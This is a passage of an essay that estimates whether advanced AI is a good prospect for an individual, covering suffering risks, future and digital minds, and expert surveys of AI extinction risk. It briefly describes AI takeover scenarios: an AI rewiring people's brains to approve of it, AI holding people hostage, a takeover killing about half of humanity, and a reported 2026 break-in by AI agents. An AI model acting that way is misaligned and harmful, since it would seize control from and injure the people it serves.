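The best reply is that this may not be true of the brains people could have later. A superintelligence that can stop aging might also be able to make people capable of much greater happiness. The same knowledge could make pain worse, but hardly anyone would want that, while many people would want to be capable of more happiness. The reply applies to the woman of 40 only if she would let someone alter her brain and would still regard the happier person as herself.

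Evolution produced both the wish to stay alive and the horror of pain. Some people dismiss the wish to stay alive as an instinct that animals would have whether or not their lives were worth living. Anyone who dismisses it because it evolved needs some other reason to trust the horror of pain.

Misery may also be simpler to produce. DiGiovanni suggests that an excellent future needs many conditions at once, while a massive increase in suffering may need only one. A woman with good friends, freedom and interesting work can still be miserable if she is in constant pain. This is a good reason to expect many attempts at an excellent life to fall short, but falling short usually means an ordinary or disappointing life. People also put far more effort into making lives good than into making them terrible.

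### Whether any happiness could make up for it

Suffering-focused views give the prevention of suffering more moral weight than other goals. In the weaker versions that DiGiovanni describes, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also brings a much greater amount of good. These versions can be represented by a larger s in the expected-welfare sum. In the stronger, lexical versions, avoiding extreme suffering always takes priority over other goals. No number of happy years can make up for such suffering, so no finite value of s represents the view.

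The strongest support for the lexical view comes from people in the worst pain, who would give up any future happiness to make it stop. People who have never felt such pain may not know what they are agreeing to when they accept a risk of it. The usual reply is that everyone accepts such risks. A person who drives to a concert takes a tiny chance of burning to death in a crash for a pleasant evening. The trip would be wrong on a strict lexical view if staying at home were even slightly safer.

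A defender of the lexical view could answer that drivers ignore tiny risks rather than judging them worthwhile. That may be true of most drivers, but people who think carefully about the danger still go to concerts. The lexical view also needs a sharp boundary between pain that enough happiness could compensate for and slightly worse pain that no amount could. A difference that the sufferer could hardly notice would then matter more than a thousand years of good life. A very large but finite s avoids both problems and still gives great weight to the victims' suffering.

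Even the lexical view doesn't automatically count against AI, because people already die in agony from cancer, burns and war. The view would favour AI if better medicine and fewer wars reduced the woman's chance of extreme suffering by more than cruel rulers and AI conflicts increased it.

Trading happiness against suffering is also easier to justify within one life than between lives. The woman of 40 might accept a small risk of misery for a large chance of a long and happy life, since both prospects are hers. If everyone else became happy while she was tortured, humanity's average welfare could be high, but the others' happiness would not compensate her.

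### Whether people could leave

Every calculation so far assumes that people can't leave a life they find worse than death. If the woman of 40 could leave the miserable life in the third row of her table after one year instead of 1,400, that row would contribute −0.02 instead of −28, and her total would rise from −2.1 to almost 26. If she could leave in nine cases out of ten, the total would still be about 23. The chance of being trapped therefore matters more than the chance that life becomes unbearable for a while.

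How likely someone is to be trapped depends on why the misery exists. An AI that kept people around out of mild curiosity might not care whether they lived or died. A torturer or an AI holding hostages would care, because either would lose something if the victim died, and might have the surveillance and medicine to prevent it. People would probably have the most freedom to leave before a hostile ruler or AI had secured its power, but that is also when they would find it hardest to know how bad things would get.

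In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it strongly. These people might say they were content and not want to leave. Whether to count their years as good, bad or missing in the sum depends on whether they are still the same people, which can't be determined from their own reports.

Dying before AI arrives is not a sensible precaution against such a fate, even though it would prevent it. It would give up decades of ordinary life and any chance of a good outcome because of probabilities that nobody has measured. Gooen changed the average in his calculation more than 200,000-fold after one comment. Death is also irreversible, whereas a person who waits can see what happens. Anyone considering suicide because of these possibilities should talk to a doctor or a crisis line.

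## Future people, animals and digital minds

The calculations so far cover only people alive today. On the impersonal view, they leave out nearly all the welfare at stake, because humanity could last a very long time and extinction would prevent every later life.

### What extinction would cost

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives a civilisation could support if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars and that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second. If a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, those computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. Each century of delay would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. If only biological people count, and ten billion can live around each star, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer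 lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because one percent of a billion years is ten million years.

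The argument also works without other galaxies. Suppose that, if humanity survives, ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next million years. That is 10,000 trillion years of life. The eight billion people now alive have 0.32 trillion years left between them, or 11.2 trillion if a launch succeeds and they each live 1,400 years. When the later years are the same with or without AI, the break-even risk is

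1 − (0.32 + 10,000) / (11.2 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

For present people alone it was 97%.

The 0.1% figure applies if humanity would be safe without AI. If humanity had a 20% chance of dying out early from other causes, the break-even risk would be about 20%. If a successful launch also made the later future twice as valuable, a risk of about 50% would be tolerable even if humanity would be safe without AI. The impersonal view can therefore justify a large risk when the alternative is never to build AI.

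Haste is much harder to justify. The next table compares launching now, at a 20% risk of extinction, with launching in a century, at a 19% risk, assuming that nobody alive today will live that long.

| Whose years count | Launch now | Launch in a century |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 9 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
| Everyone | 8,009 trillion | 8,100 trillion |

Waiting deprives present people of almost nine trillion years of life, while reducing risk by one percentage point gives later people 100 trillion. Bostrom identified this conflict in 2003, writing that a utilitarian who cares only about effects on particular people would have to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, whereas one who cares about total welfare should always choose safety over speed.

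### Whether the long future would be good

All of this assumes that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since most people think even present lives are worth living. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) examined it in detail in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future people will want, because people with very powerful technology will largely get it. Future people might want what we would want after long reflection, or things we don't care about either way. They are much less likely to want exactly what we consider bad, since few possible goals are the exact opposite of ours. Deliberate effort should therefore do more good than harm, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect settling space to have positive value on most views that judge a future by the welfare in it, though not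 on strongly suffering-focused ones.

However, harm can also be a side effect, as in factory farms, which nobody built in order to hurt animals. We also can't count on our descendants to call off the settlement of space if it turns out badly, because the people or machines that would do the most damage are the least likely to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of being able to call it off at only 0.07, in a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

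DiGiovanni, whose guide to s-risks came up earlier, wrote a critique of their article. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues recommend this critique in their own critical reply. One of DiGiovanni's objections is to the article's method of adding up welfare. If enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, a world with billions of people in agony can be better than one in which everybody flourishes, as long as the first also contains a vast number of lives barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this unacceptable. Avoiding this conclusion means treating some suffering as impossible to make up for, which again raises the problem of where to draw the line.

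Another objection is that future people could share our values and still spread suffering. Civilisations that last will tend to value survival and growth, and they may see filling planets with life as a kindness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that humanity might relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it causes, assuming that future people put 40 times as much effort into helping as into harming. DiGiovanni assumes a ratio of ten to one at most, which reverses the result. No evidence available today could show whether 40 or ten is nearer the truth, so neither conclusion deserves much confidence.

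DiGiovanni strongly opposes trying to cause extinction, because of moral uncertainty and the importance of cooperating with people who have other values. DiGiovanni instead favours work on making the future better if humanity survives.

Extinction caused by AI might not leave the universe empty either. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a misaligned AI would probably settle space itself, and might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools without regard for their welfare. They think a future shaped by human values would be better on nearly every moral view. DiGiovanni suggests, very tentatively, that such an AI might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Counting everything after a catastrophe as zero is correct for the woman of 40, but it is only a guess on the impersonal view.

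Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that any effort to secure a long happy future also makes a long miserable one more likely, though perhaps by a smaller amount. According to *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), someone who is sufficiently ignorant of whether the future will be good or bad should consider some global health charities a better use of money than reducing existential risk.

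The expected value of the far future may not exist. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prizes alternate between good and bad, and grow so fast that multiplying each by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the far future may be like this, since humanity might survive past the point where our evidence is informative. He thinks a stronger theory than ordinary expected value could still rank our options. The woman's own sum avoids this problem, because with a constant hazard rate extremely long lives are too improbable to cause it.

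### How much survival secures

Even a good future could be far worse than the best one available. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the value of the future if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Improving that future from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible one would raise the expected value as much as removing all the risk.

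These figures are close to MacAskill's views. The low 10% comes from the idea that one serious flaw can remove most of a future's value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace. It could still fall far short of what was possible if, for instance, a much larger civilisation would have been much better. They suggest valuing a future by multiplying its scores on several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are five factors and each score is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score is 50% but the average product is about 3%.

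On their measure of value, a future worth less than half of the best one is by definition worse than a coin toss between the best one and extinction. Most people would resist this conclusion, and someone already living in the common-sense utopia would be unlikely to agree to the toss. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor to the series warned against thinking of a future as barren just because it achieves a tiny fraction of the value of the best one.

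The estimates are also unstable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be, and raised this to between 5% and 10% after studying the arguments. He also accepts that improving the long-run future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe. Even a problem 36 times as large is a worse target if an hour's work on it does a hundredth as much good.

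The essays mostly set aside futures that are worse than nothing. If surviving futures averaged −5% instead of 10%, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value from −4% to −5%. Improving those futures would still raise the expected value, so MacAskill and DiGiovanni can agree on a good deal of practical work while disagreeing about whether the future is likely to be good.

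### Why animals could decide the total

Brauner and Grosse-Holz count three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish and at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every person alive. They judge that the average life on a factory farm, where 93% of farmed animals live, is probably below the zero point. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over the past few centuries. If AI made the economy several times larger, people could buy much more meat, or make it without animals.

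Wild animals are harder to judge. Most belong to small species that produce many young, nearly all of which die early and often painfully. Whether their suffering outweighs human happiness depends on how much an insect's experience counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which people take animals to other planets. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person under the first method and a thousandth under the second, and there is no accepted way to choose between them.

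People might never take wildlife into space. DiGiovanni argues that even a 0.0001% chance of filling a million planets with wildlife would matter, because in expectation that adds another Earth's worth of wild animals. The multiplication is correct, but the probability is invented. A probability a thousand times smaller would be no harder to defend, and it would add only a thousandth of an Earth's worth.

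### Why digital minds could matter even more

By Bostrom's 2003 figures, computers could support a million billion times as many minds as planets could. Even if the chance that those minds feel anything were only one in a million, the expected number of sentient digital minds would be a billion times the number of biological people.

Evolution may have made animals' pains stronger than their pleasures, but a designer could make a digital mind without that imbalance. Its welfare would then depend on the designer's aims and costs. If contented minds work as well as miserable ones, a little concern from their makers could be enough to make their lives good on balance. If treating them well costs money, factory farming is a discouraging precedent. Forethought notes that many groups of people won better treatment by protesting and striking, which farmed animals can't do. Digital minds might not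 protest either, because their makers could design them never to complain.

Treating digital minds generously could also be dangerous. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society that gives digital minds the vote, and soon they outnumber human voters. If human values matter in some special way, most of what is worth having could be lost. But if it is wrong to own a being that can be wronged, a world of digital servants would be a moral disaster even if every servant enjoyed the work.

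Nobody can yet establish whether an AI system feels anything. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an estimate by the Open Philanthropy Project that cows are 80% likely to be conscious. Cows have brains built much like ours and react to injury much as we do. A language model lacks both similarities, and it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so its claim to be in pain is weak evidence that it is. Its denial is equally weak evidence, because developers can train it to deny having feelings.

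Suppose there are a thousand digital minds for every person, and a year of the person's life has a weight of 1. If the digital minds are conscious and each of their years has a weight of −0.01, together they contribute −10, against the person's +1. Someone who thinks they have a 5% chance of being conscious would count them as −0.5, making the total positive. At 20%, they would count as −2, making the total negative. If the weight were +0.01 instead, the total would be positive at any probability. So even if we learned that digital minds are conscious, we would still need to know whether their experiences were pleasant to judge whether creating them was good. At present we know neither that nor whether they would be conscious.

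### Whether possible people have a claim to exist

A defender of the person-affecting view can reject the long-run calculation without settling these questions. On this view, if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later lose nothing, because they never exist. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* considers the view that creating happy people matters much less than improving people's lives, or doesn't matter at all. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the loss of future generations would not make it trillions of times worse.

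This matches how most people think about having children. Couples who decide against having a child don't feel they have wronged someone, however happy the child would have been.

The main objection to the person-affecting view is that our choices affect who will exist. A different policy on AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Suppose a reckless policy leads to a population in 2300 whose years have a weight of 0.5, while a careful policy would have led to an equally large population of other people with a weight of 1.5. The reckless policy makes nobody in 2300 worse off, because the people living then would otherwise never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, its effects on them therefore don't make it wrong to choose. Bostrom accepted in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that, on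 the person-affecting view, effects on which future people exist give us no general moral reason to act.

That seems too much to accept, and many people who see no value in creating happy lives will reject it. One participant in a *Discussion Thread* on existential choices saw no reason to ensure, for their own sake, that future beings exist, but would still prioritize their welfare because there could be so many of them. Someone who holds this position can avoid the reckless policy only by comparing the populations of 2300 regardless of whether they contain the same individuals, which is already a step towards the impersonal view.

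Another possible repair is to count the misery of people we create but not their happiness. This explains why having a child who would only suffer is wrong and remaining childless isn't. But any large future will contain some miserable lives, and if happy lives can't offset them, later generations always count against survival.

Extinction might also be bad for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses recent arguments that humanity's existence is valuable in itself. Someone who accepts these arguments could consider extinction worse than eight billion early deaths, even if they deny that possible people have claims on us.

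It is also possible to give some weight to each view. In the comparison between launching now and waiting a century, waiting is better if a year of a later person's life counts for at least 9% as much as a year of a present person's. If the future were as large as Bostrom imagined in 2003, a far smaller weight would be enough, provided the average later life was above the zero point.

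## What experts say about good and catastrophic outcomes

The example of the 40-year-old woman has so far used invented probabilities. Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has collected estimates from people who publish AI research by asking them how advanced AI will affect humanity. Its two latest surveys took place in October 2023 and December 2024. In 2023, most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But in both years, about half put the chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome at 10% or more.

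### How researchers divide their probabilities

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines need only have this ability, whether or not anyone uses them, so HLMI might exist for years before it transformed society.

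The survey told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity "in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of impact: extremely good (such as fast-growing human flourishing), good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

The researchers surveyed gave a median probability of 10% to an extremely good impact and 5% to an extremely bad one. The mean for an extremely bad impact was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave it very large probabilities. Seven years earlier, in 2016, the median for an extremely good impact was 20%, while the median for an extremely bad one was already 5%.

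Between the extremes, most researchers seem to expect something moderately good. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and others that used the same five categories. Its medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 2% for extremely bad. (They add up to only 75% because each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers.)

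In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

The number of optimists is a poor guide to expected welfare, because the gains and losses in the five categories differ so much in size. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance to a future in which the woman gains three good years, 30% to one that makes no difference to her, and 20% to everyone dying, in which case she loses the 30 years of her baseline. The researcher counts as an optimist, but the woman's expected welfare falls by 4.5 years. Another researcher might give 60% to everyone dying, 30% to no difference and 10% to Bostrom's 1,400 years. That researcher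 counts as a pessimist, though the woman would gain about 119 years on average.

### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

Each respondent in 2023 also answered one of three more direct questions. The most general asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median was 10%, higher than for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. The third version set a limit of 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its mean as 14.4%.

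AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The mean answer to the general question had risen to 18.3%, and the median had doubled to 10%. When AI Impacts combined all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

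The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump between them when only a few people change their answers. The share of respondents across the three versions who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

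The 2024 survey also predates the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the other incidents of 2026. The researchers might give higher figures now.

The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and disempowered people could live on, so the woman can't enter the full 10% as her chance of being killed. If a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, as Greenblatt guessed, a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment would mean roughly a 5% chance of being killed. The other 5% belongs in the survival part of her table, with whatever quality weight she gives life under such an AI.

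The general question also has no deadline, and a disaster in 2200 would not threaten someone who is 40 today. But the mean for the next 100 years was 14.4%, only slightly lower than the 16.2% mean with no time limit, which suggests that researchers expect most of the danger within a century. Much of it could fall within her lifetime. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. In the 2024 survey, that date moved to 2042, when she will be 56.

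### Smaller disasters and the extinction of everyone

Questions about extinction alone get lower estimates. In a 2022 study by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general.

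Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm, despite their low figure. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel for the chance of an AI-related event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. The two studies surveyed different groups four years apart, but together they suggest that superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about whether such events would lead to the end of humanity.

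A disaster of that size would barely affect the woman's own calculation. If it killed 50 people at random out of eight billion, her chance of dying in it would be one in 160 million. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage but hardly changed life expectancy in the rest of the world. Such an event could still matter to her as evidence of how well people control AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used a higher threshold for deaths, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about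 85%. The experts' estimates imply a lower chance because the risks overlap. A single cyberattack, for instance, could count as misuse, as a dangerous capability and as a result of competition between companies.

Even so, these experts appear more pessimistic than the LEAP panel, whose 62% figure covers a period about five times as long and includes events with far fewer deaths. But even a million deaths is only about one person in 8,000. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean anything from an expensive cyberattack to the death of everyone, and only the latter much affects the estimate of how long she will live.

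### Hope for the country and caution about speed

Other surveys ask whether AI will do good overall. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the same period and has a nearly identical result for experts, 57.5%. Superforecasters were more hopeful, at 69.8%. The figure for members of the public on the LEAP panel was 42%, more than twice Pew's 17%, but they had been answering questions about AI for months, which may have changed their opinions.

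AI could have a positive effect over 20 years and still cause a disaster afterwards. A "positive" answer also doesn't rule out a sizeable risk within the 20 years, since someone who sees an 85% chance of great benefits and a 15% chance of extinction will probably choose it. These surveys are evidence of which outcome people consider most likely, but they don't measure how much probability people give to the others.

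Hopeful researchers can still want AI to develop more slowly. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, the current speed of 27% and faster progress of 39%. Portfolio reports that a year later the figures were 34%, 29% and 34%. The share who preferred slower progress had hardly changed, but the share who wanted "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9% of all respondents.

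The balance of opinion may have shifted further by autumn 2026. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. These figures match Sandle's (2026) November report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. With only 103 respondents, the true share among similar researchers could easily be ten points higher or lower. AI Impacts also asked a different question, so the rise from its 34% to 55% here is weak evidence of how far opinion has moved.

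The same researchers were fairly hopeful about the long run. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Even so, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Wanting to slow down a technology is consistent with thinking it will probably be good. Even in the hopeful version of the woman's numbers, she did best if the launch came five years later.

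When Cybernews asked researchers to name the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, such as the concentration of power. Both ranked ahead of misaligned AI. Many of these researchers seem at least as concerned about P(good if aligned) as about P(aligned) in the earlier formula.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Responsible AI UK calls this a corrective to media hype, but the result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who is sure that AI will spread false information and gives extinction a 5% chance may well spend more time worrying about false information,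 even though the chance of extinction would matter far more in the expected-welfare sum.

### What individuals have estimated

Well-known researchers often give a single probability of doom from AI, which insiders call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can establish these odds and that people disagree about whether doom means only extinction or also includes outcomes that leave survivors.

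The figures for Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda come from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compiled the other estimates in 2025 from Wikipedia and similar collections, without dating the individual estimates. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how many years of ordinary quality a survivor would need to match the woman's 30-year baseline if each figure is taken as the chance that everyone dies when AI arrives.

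| Person | Estimate | Date | What it refers to | Years needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | over 95% | 2025 list | doom, not further defined | over 600 |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | 2026 | human extinction | about 60 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 2025 list | doom, not further defined | 33 to 40 |
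| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | 2025 list | doom, not further defined | 33 to 38 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | 2026 | human extinction | at least 33 |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | under 0.01% | 2025 list | doom, not further defined | 30 years and a day |

One extra day of life would compensate the woman for the risk if LeCun is right, but she would need at least a treatment that stops aging if Yudkowsky is. Hinton and Nanda differ little in practice, and a medical advance that gave her eight more good years would compensate her for most risks between 10% and 20%. Amodei's place in the table is striking because he also wrote the essay predicting that lifespans might double. Like most of the people AI Impacts surveyed, he takes both very good and catastrophic outcomes seriously.

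Two of the table's figures come from Palisade Research's interviews with people who were willing to talk about the danger. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and many of them work on safety. It doesn't claim that they represent their companies. Nanda, who called his own figure of 10% absurdly high, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work was reducing the risk.

Other prominent warnings are hard to convert into a probability. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible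 loss of control "in the very near term". One reader might take "meaningful" to be 2% and another 40%. The woman would need less than one extra year of life to compensate for a 2% risk, but 20 extra years for a 40% risk.

### Few questions about anyone's own life

Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give some probability to both very good and very bad outcomes, and the smaller surveys show a similar mixture of hope and fear. But respondents were nearly always judging the prospects of humanity or of a country. The HLMI question is about the long run, so a researcher could reasonably call the outcome extremely good if people flourish from 2150 onwards, even if everyone now alive dies at the usual age. The median of 10% for an extremely good impact therefore isn't an estimate of the woman's chance of a long life.

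Survey answers about daily life are less encouraging than the general optimism suggests. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 58.3% expected the same for making difficult decisions. But 68.4% expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters. If these majorities are right, the woman might live in a more capable society but have fewer close friends, which is a reason to keep her quality weight modest.

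AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked about meaning as well as survival, but only about how much concern it deserved. Of 11 scenarios, the one in which automation makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives received the fewest answers of "extreme concern", though more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question doesn't show whether respondents thought such a loss of meaning was unlikely, or likely but bearable.

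The main exception is the LEAP survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer of 2026. Its forecasts of lifespan and life satisfaction implied that rapid AI progress might give the woman about six more years than slow progress. If she gains those six years over her 30-year baseline, she breaks even at a catastrophe risk of about 17% (six divided by 36). The median answer to the 2024 question about extinction or disempowerment, 10%, is below this threshold, and the mean, 18.3%, is just above it.

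So if she counts both extinction and disempowerment as death, AI is a slightly good prospect for her on the median forecast and a slightly bad one on the mean. If only half of the combined probability of those outcomes is a risk of being killed, and life for the disempowered is about as good as her baseline, her risk of death falls to 5% on the median and 9% on the mean. Her expected gain from AI is then almost four years on the median and just over two on the mean.

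## How reliable expert forecasts of AI are

An error of a few percentage points in the estimates from AI Impacts' 2024 survey would be enough to change whether AI looks like good news for the 40-year-old woman, and there are reasons to expect larger errors.

### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey invitation to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 21% in 2016.

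A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried about this, and suggested writing to about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them $100 each. AI Impacts, which usually pays $50, had already tried $100, and if anything fewer people replied. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Christiano asked for a numerical estimate of how large the bias might be.

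In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among the researchers invited would be 34%. They would have to be about 20 times as likely to reply for the true share to be only 5%.

Grace, who leads the surveys, argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that the bias in who responds is probably small. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022, Grace also sent invitations under the names of different institutions, some known for worrying about AI, and saw no systematic difference in who replied.

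Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of interest in the subject. Some of the bias may even have lowered the survey's risk estimates, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply gave higher risks.

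This check can't detect researchers who ignored the survey because they consider the whole subject silly. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 51% would fall to about 46%. The survey therefore seems good enough to show that at least a large minority of researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't establish whether the average is 14% or 18%.

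The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, because they sample people who publish at venues where those companies now publish less. These researchers may know more than anyone else about the newest systems. In the first three LEAP surveys, experts from industry, universities and policy organisations gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20. But only 20 of LEAP's experts worked at any of five leading companies, too few to show whether people at those companies forecast differently.

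Other surveys have different weaknesses. O'Donovan (2026) concludes from a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that they are much more "normal" than their public image, and argues that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Grace objects that only 4% of invitees took part and that the survey team apparently excluded 20% of the completed answers. The first objection is good, but the second is weaker because Grace's own organization, AI Impacts, dropped 23% of its replies in 2024, though it gave a reason.

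*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited experts partly through colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form. It defined an expert as someone who knows about identifying or dealing with harm from AI. People who choose that work probably worry about AI more than most researchers do, which may be one reason the results were so gloomy.

### What the wording changes

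AI Impacts asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. It asks others when labour will be fully automated, meaning that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which each group thought its milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

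| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

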